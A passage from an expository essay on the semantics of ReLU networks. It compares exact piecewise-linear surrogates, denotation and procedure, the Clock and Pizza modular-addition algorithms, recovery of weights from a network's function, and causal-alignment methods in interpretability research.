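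The result seems to conflict with that of Gamba and colleagues, whose ResNets had more regions when the labels were corrupted. The difference may be that those ResNets memorised their labels, whereas the networks in the later study failed to learn the hardest tasks. If so, the collapse in the number of regions does reflect behaviour, because it shows that the network has not learned the task. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to small, fully connected networks with few inputs.

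### Which inputs should count?

An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades of grey, which allows about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ different images. Nearly all of them look like static. The dataset contains 70,000 images of digits. A global surrogate also describes the network's output for all the static, and for pixel values that no image file can contain, such as −5. Schlüter's thesis calls inputs like noise ill-formed. Training did not include such inputs, so the surrogate's formulas for them are a by-product of what the network learned from other inputs.

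This is a reason to define a network's meaning relative to the inputs it is for. Black and colleagues similarly argue that a direction in the space of internal states has a meaning only within a "distribution of validity". Programmers already do something similar with specifications, which often have a precondition stating what the input must satisfy. Two programs that agree on all such inputs are equally correct, even if they differ on others. For example, x and max(0, x) are interchangeable as long as x is never negative.

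One can restrict an exact surrogate to a domain defined by affine inequalities, such as all pixel values between 0 and 1, by adding the inequalities to the path condition at the root of the tree. The tree remains exact on that domain, and pruning removes every leaf outside it. The census trees were restricted this way. But no short list of inequalities separates pictures of digits from static, so a domain that is easy to write down still contains mostly ill-formed inputs.

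The alternative is to weight inputs by how likely they are. This is closer to what people mean by "realistic", but the true distribution of images is known only through samples. In 2021, Trimmel and colleagues compressed a trained network by keeping only the regions that contain at least one training example. According to Gamba and colleagues, the compressed version only partly recovered the original's performance. New real inputs may also fall in regions that contain no training examples.

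Weighting by likelihood also hides the inputs a safety analyst most wants to know about. The altered coat that a network classified as a bag was very unlikely to occur in the dataset, but someone could produce it on purpose. And if meaning depends on the distribution, the same network means something different in a country with different road signs, even though its output for every input is the same. It seems better to keep the denotation defined on all inputs and to state separately which inputs a particular analysis covers. The surrogate can then still be said to represent the denotation, although most of a global surrogate may describe inputs that nobody will ever use.

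### Merging regions within an error bound

A defender of regions can accept that many boundaries are trivial and propose merging neighbouring regions whenever a single affine formula describes them all to within a chosen error ε. The resulting surrogate would be coarser, but its output would be guaranteed to stay within ε of the network's. The merged regions would resemble the groups of similar regions that Black and colleagues call features, although those groups come without a guarantee. Gamba and colleagues suggest a related change to how regions are counted, which would give redundant regions less weight.

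The merging has to compare each new formula with the original function, because small differences between neighbours can add up. Suppose a network approximates x² between 0 and 1 with 100 equal segments that join points on the curve. The slopes of neighbouring segments differ by only 0.02, but the first slope is 0.01 and the last is 1.99. Merging neighbours because their slopes are similar would eventually merge all 100 segments into one line, and even the best single line is off by about 0.125 somewhere. If the merging must instead keep the final error below 0.01, four pieces are enough.

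This describes the function much better for most purposes, and for this example it answers the complaint about noise. A second network that approximated x² just as closely with different segments could use the same four pieces. But the choice of pieces is not unique. Cutting at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 keeps the error below 0.01, and so does cutting at 0.28, 0.56 and 0.84. With ε = 0.04, two pieces are enough. The coarser pieces therefore depend on the tolerance and the merging procedure as well as the function, whereas the exact linear regions depend on the function alone.

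Anyone who wants to merge regions within an error bound must also first choose a bounded set of inputs. In the first example, replacing 1.001x − 0.0005 with x causes an error of at most 0.0005 up to x = 1, but the error is almost 1 at x = 1,000 and keeps growing. If two regions extend to infinity with different slopes along the line, no single linear formula can stay close to both.

If the merged surrogate changes each of a classifier's scores by at most ε, the predicted class is certain to stay the same only where the highest score exceeds every other score by more than 2ε. Close to the border between two classes, the surrogate can give the wrong class, however small ε is. It has to keep the exact formulas for those inputs if the classes must be right.

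A finished merger is easy to check by comparing the two trees with the ε-similarity test. But for a large network, one cannot build the full tree and simplify it afterwards. Regions would have to be merged after each layer, and later layers can amplify the error. If the rest of the network can multiply a difference by up to 10, an error of 0.0005 may become 0.005, and each further layer with merged regions adds its own error. Gross and colleagues had the same problem with their approximations of small transformers.

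## Does the input–output function exhaust a network's meaning?

So far, the question has been how well an exact surrogate represents the function a network computes. But that function may not be all there is to represent. This section therefore uses all three senses of "semantics": the denotation, the procedure, and what the internal states stand for.

### What denotations are good for

Programming-language theorists who identify a program's meaning with its denotation leave out the steps by which the program runs because many questions do not depend on them. A compiler may rewrite a program to make it faster, and the rewrite is correct if the denotation stays the same. Verifying whether an output ever exceeds 1 requires reasoning only about outputs.

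Denotations also make substitution safe, because the denotation of a whole depends only on the denotations of its parts. For example, an engineer can replace a subnetwork that computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which always equals x, with a single affine layer without changing the output of any larger network that contains it.

This guarantee does not cover what happens when the network is trained further. The two-unit network can be written as w₁·max(0, x) − w₂·max(0, −x) with both weights equal to 1, and the affine layer as w·x with w = 1. Suppose only these weights are trained, on a single example with input 1 and target 2. The second unit is off at x = 1, so training leaves w₂ unchanged. If one step raises w₁ and w to 1.5, both networks return 1.5 at x = 1, but at x = −1 the two-unit network still returns −1 while the affine layer returns −1.5. Two networks with the same denotation can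 therefore learn different things from the same example, so predicting the effect of training requires knowing more than the function.

### Two ways to sort a list

Selection sort finds the smallest number in a list, swaps it into first place and repeats this with the rest. Merge sort sorts short blocks, then merges neighbouring blocks into longer ones. Given the list 3, 4, 2, 1, selection sort has 1, 4, 2, 3 after one round, while merge sort has 3, 4, 1, 2 after sorting each pair. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4. On 1,000 numbers, selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000.

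The two programs have the same denotation because they return the same result for every list. One cannot tell from the denotation why one program is so much slower than the other, or what will be in memory if it is stopped halfway.

ReLU networks can run versions of both procedures on fixed-length lists, because a single unit can sort two numbers. The smaller of x and y is x − max(0, x − y), and the larger is y + max(0, x − y). If residual connections carry the numbers forward, so that the ReLUs only make comparisons, the pruned tree for four numbers has 24 leaves for either procedure, one for each possible order. The two trees have the same 24 formulas at their leaves, but they can make the comparisons in a different sequence.

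### What the surrogate discards

The tree therefore keeps the tests but not the lists of numbers between them. Schlüter and colleagues point out in a footnote that canonical forms such as the pair (W, b) make it impossible to trace the history of operations. For example, doubling then tripling a number, tripling then doubling it, and multiplying it by six all give the pair (6, 0).

This loss is deliberate, because the feature that causes it also makes formulas easy to compare. But the formula can leave out more than arithmetic steps. In the earlier example, x₂ affected the network through two units, but its effects cancelled, so it doesn't appear in the exact formula.

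One could keep the history by storing every intermediate formula at the nodes of the tree. The tree would then describe the whole procedure, but it would also bring back the hidden layers, and Schlüter counts their removal as an advantage. Without these formulas, the tree contains less than the procedure but more than the denotation, since networks with the same function can have different trees.

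### The Clock and the Pizza

People designed the two sorting procedures, but training can also produce different algorithms for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and subtract 59 if the sum is 59 or more. They trained each network on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 possible pairs and kept only the networks that answered all the others correctly.

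Each network learns a vector for every number and scores each of the 59 possible answers, and the answer with the highest score is its output. Many networks arrange the numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face, and there are two main ways to add numbers on such a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers. If the numbers have the angles α and β, the network can obtain the cosine of the sum from

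cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β,

and the sine in a similar way. The score for an answer with the angle γ is cos(α + β − γ), which is 1 for the right answer. This requires the network to multiply numbers that depend on the input, which its attention mechanism allows it to do.

The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle:

cos((α − β)/2) · (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2)).

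All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the slice of the circle in which the midpoint lies reveals the sum. The midpoint gives only half the required angle, but |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so the network can double the angle using absolute values. ReLUs can compute these easily, as in the |x − y| network. The score is now approximately

|cos((α − β)/2)| · cos(α + β − γ).

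The extra factor makes the score depend on how far apart the two numbers are. On an ordinary clock face with 12 hours, the formulas give these scores for the right answer:

| Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and Pizza gives every answer a score of 0. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The trained network compensates by combining several circles, each with the numbers spaced differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and with three circles it was 91.4%.

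The architecture strongly influences which algorithm a network learns. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn Clock, while those with fixed attention weights tended to learn Pizza. Only about a third of the successful one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out which algorithms those networks used.

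#### Do the networks share a function?

The Clock and Pizza networks give the same answer to each of the 3,481 sums but assign different scores to the possible answers. Zhong and colleagues use two measures of these scores to tell the networks apart. The first tests how much the score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. The second compares how the scores respond to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The responses to the two vectors were 99% similar in a typical Pizza network and 33% similar in a typical Clock network.

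Both measures depend only on the function from vectors to scores. If a network's denotation is this function, the two networks have different denotations, and the difference helps to reveal the algorithm. If the denotation is instead the table of 3,481 answers, the networks have the same denotation but different procedures. We therefore have to decide what counts as input and output before asking whether the denotation leaves anything out.

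An exact piecewise-linear surrogate that takes vectors and returns scores would preserve the difference. One could exist for the network with fixed attention, which is itself piecewise linear, but not for the one with ordinary softmax attention.

The number of procedures also depends on the level of detail in the description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5 is 11. In both kinds of network, groups of units respond to evenly spaced numbers, such as every fourth one, and the groups together single out the answer. This description leaves out how a network computes an angle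 from two vectors, which is the step where Clock and Pizza differ.

### Recovering the weights from the function

In many ReLU networks, the function determines the weights, and the weights determine every step of the computation. This is a geometric reply to the claim that a denotation leaves out the procedure.

Reordering the units in a layer never changes the function. Neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. For instance, 2·max(0, x) equals max(0, 2x). Few people would say either change produces a different procedure, so researchers ask whether the function determines the weights up to these two symmetries.

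*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) recovers a network's weights from the boundaries between its linear regions. For a first-layer unit, the equation of its hyperplane gives the weights up to a common factor. The boundary of a later unit bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one, and the size of the bend gives the weight between them.

For example, let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, y), and let a second-layer unit compute max(0, h₁ + 2h₂ − 2). Its boundary is the line 2y = 2 where x is negative and the line x + 2y = 2 where both inputs are positive. The boundary bends at x = 0 because h₁ begins to contribute there. Comparing the two equations shows that the weight on h₁ is half the weight on h₂.

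Rolnick and Körding prove that the boundaries determine the architecture and all the hidden layers' weights and biases, up to the two symmetries, under three conditions:

- Neighbouring activation regions never share an affine formula, so every boundary is visible in the output.
- The boundaries of any two connected units cross somewhere.
- The network does not belong to a set of exceptions so small that random weights have no chance of producing one.

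Under these conditions, an algorithm can also find the boundaries by querying the network, without seeing its weights. It searches along straight lines through the input space for points where the slope of the output changes. In tests, it very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

The second condition can fail. Let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 3), and let a second-layer unit compute max(0, 1 − h₁ + w·h₂). For any w up to 1, this unit is on only when x is below 1, and h₂ is on only when x is above 3. The weight w therefore never affects the output, and nobody can recover it from the function. At x = 4, for example, the unit's weighted sum is −3 if w is 0 and −2 if w is 1, but the ReLU turns both into 0. The two units are still never on together after small changes to the other weights, so such networks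 have a positive probability under random weights.

#### When function fixes parameters

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, consider networks with one output, at least two units in every hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. For each such architecture, they construct a network and prove that its function determines its weights, up to reordering and scaling, among all networks with that architecture except a negligible set of degenerate cases.

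The hard part of the proof is working out which layer produced each boundary. A unit in the last hidden layer can have a straight boundary, just as a first-layer unit does, but no other boundary can bend at it because there are no later hidden units. Phuong and Lampert therefore choose the weights so that every first-layer boundary has a chain of later boundaries that bend at one another. They also keep at least one unit in each layer on for every input, because a layer that is entirely off would hide the boundaries from earlier layers.

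The theorem shows that such a network exists but does not show that a typical network has this property. Phuong and Lampert suggest that networks in practice may have too few crossings to have it. They also suggest that the weight settings that give almost the same function may far outnumber those that give exactly the same one.

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extend the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and two units per hidden layer, and no longer need to exclude degenerate competitors. "Most" in their title refers to architectures, not to settings of the weights. They also construct networks where removing any unit would change the function, but infinitely many weight settings beyond those the two symmetries produce still compute the same function. Superfluous units are therefore not the only reason a function can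 fail to determine the weights.

To estimate how common such failures are, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights alter the function. The scaling symmetry removes one way for each hidden unit, so the maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units. A network below the maximum has some further redundancy, and a network that reaches it probably has none. The table gives the share of sampled networks that reached the maximum:

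| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

A network's weights are more likely to be recoverable from its input–output function if the network is wide and less likely if it is deep, so the function often doesn't determine all the weights of a deep, narrow network. Algorithms can still recover most of the weights in some deep networks. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) extended such methods to small networks with eight layers, while earlier work had rarely got past the third layer.

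The geometric reply weakens the contrast between denotation and procedure but does not remove it. The function can determine the weights only if the candidates are limited, for example to networks with the same architecture. Without such a limit, one can always add two units whose contributions cancel and get a different network with the same function. A description can also determine something without stating it explicitly. For example, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but someone who knows only the rules still has to work out what it is.

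### Is a mechanism better defined?

If the denotation leaves out the procedure, the procedure may be the better candidate for a network's meaning. The procedure is well defined in one sense, since a network with given weights takes exactly one sequence of steps for each input. But these steps are as hard to understand as the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore look for a simpler algorithm that the steps carry out, and several algorithms may fit.

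Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They compared two strategies. The first finds a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right outputs on its own, and then interprets its units. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for hidden states that play the role of the algorithm's variables.

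The second strategy tests for causal alignment through interventions. Researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its hidden state with the values it takes on another input, and compare the output with the algorithm's prediction for the same replacement. If the predictions are always right, the algorithm is perfectly aligned with the network.

The |x − y| network shows why this is a useful test. At the corners of the unit square, its first unit is on only for (1, 0) and its second only for (0, 1). If 1 means "true", the units compute "x and not y" and "y and not x". The last layer appears to combine them with "or", but exclusive "or" would fit equally well because the two units are never on together. An intervention can decide between the two. If we run the network on (1, 0) but give the second unit its value for (0, 1), the output is 2, which counts as true if the threshold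 is 0.5. This agrees with "or" and rules out exclusive "or".

However, interventions do not rule out every alternative reading. If a unit's 0 means "true", the units compute "not (x and not y)" and "not (y and not x)", and the last layer computes "not both". This reading passes every intervention that the first one passes.

Méloux and colleagues found greater differences than those between these two readings, which could be called the same algorithm in different words. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. They tried only two candidate algorithms, and both aligned perfectly with the network, each in more than one place.

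This evidence comes from very small networks and logical tasks with few possible inputs, which allow many rival explanations. A richer task would rule out more of them, but a larger network also has more places where an algorithm could fit. Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that such explanations are useless. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of interventions may be good enough for someone who wants to control the network, even if another would work equally well. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know which one algorithm the network "really" uses.

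#### How much the mapping can do

Causal alignment depends on a mapping between hidden states and the algorithm's variables, and a complicated mapping can itself perform much of the algorithm's computation. Suppose a hidden layer only copies the two inputs. If the mapping can be any function, it could compute "x and not y" from the copies, and the layer would appear to represent the result.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network is perfectly aligned with every algorithm if the mapping between them may be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they achieved perfect alignment even with language models that had random weights and could not do the task.

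Researchers can avoid this by allowing only simple mappings, such as linear ones, but this assumes that networks store their variables in a simple form. Alignment is evidence about a mechanism only given such an assumption. The denotation needs no such assumption once its inputs and outputs are fixed, which is an advantage of treating it as the network's meaning.

### What internal states stand for

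Even recovering the whole network from its input–output function would reveal only its hidden units and their weights, not an interpretation of them.

A unit that activates for wheels in street photographs may also activate for plates in kitchen photographs. Whether it represents wheels, plates or round objects depends partly on the training images and on how later layers use it, neither of which is part of the input–output function.

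A state can also carry information without representing it in any useful sense. In the Pizza algorithm, the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers, so an observer could use it to estimate that difference. But the network's task is to find the sum, and for that task the varying distance makes some answers less certain. To say what the midpoint represents, we have to look at how the network uses it, which the tree does not show because it contains only the combined result.

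The function doesn't even determine what its inputs and outputs mean. The networks that learned modular addition use 59 tokens, which the researchers numbered from 0 to 58. If each token instead stood for twice its number, minus 59 if the result exceeds 58, the network would still add correctly. For example, given tokens 3 and 5, it outputs token 8, which under the new reading means that 6 plus 10 is 16. The same works for every multiplier from 1 to 58, so the network adds perfectly under 58 different readings of the tokens. Token 1 stands for the number one because Zhong and colleagues used it that way when they prepared the data.
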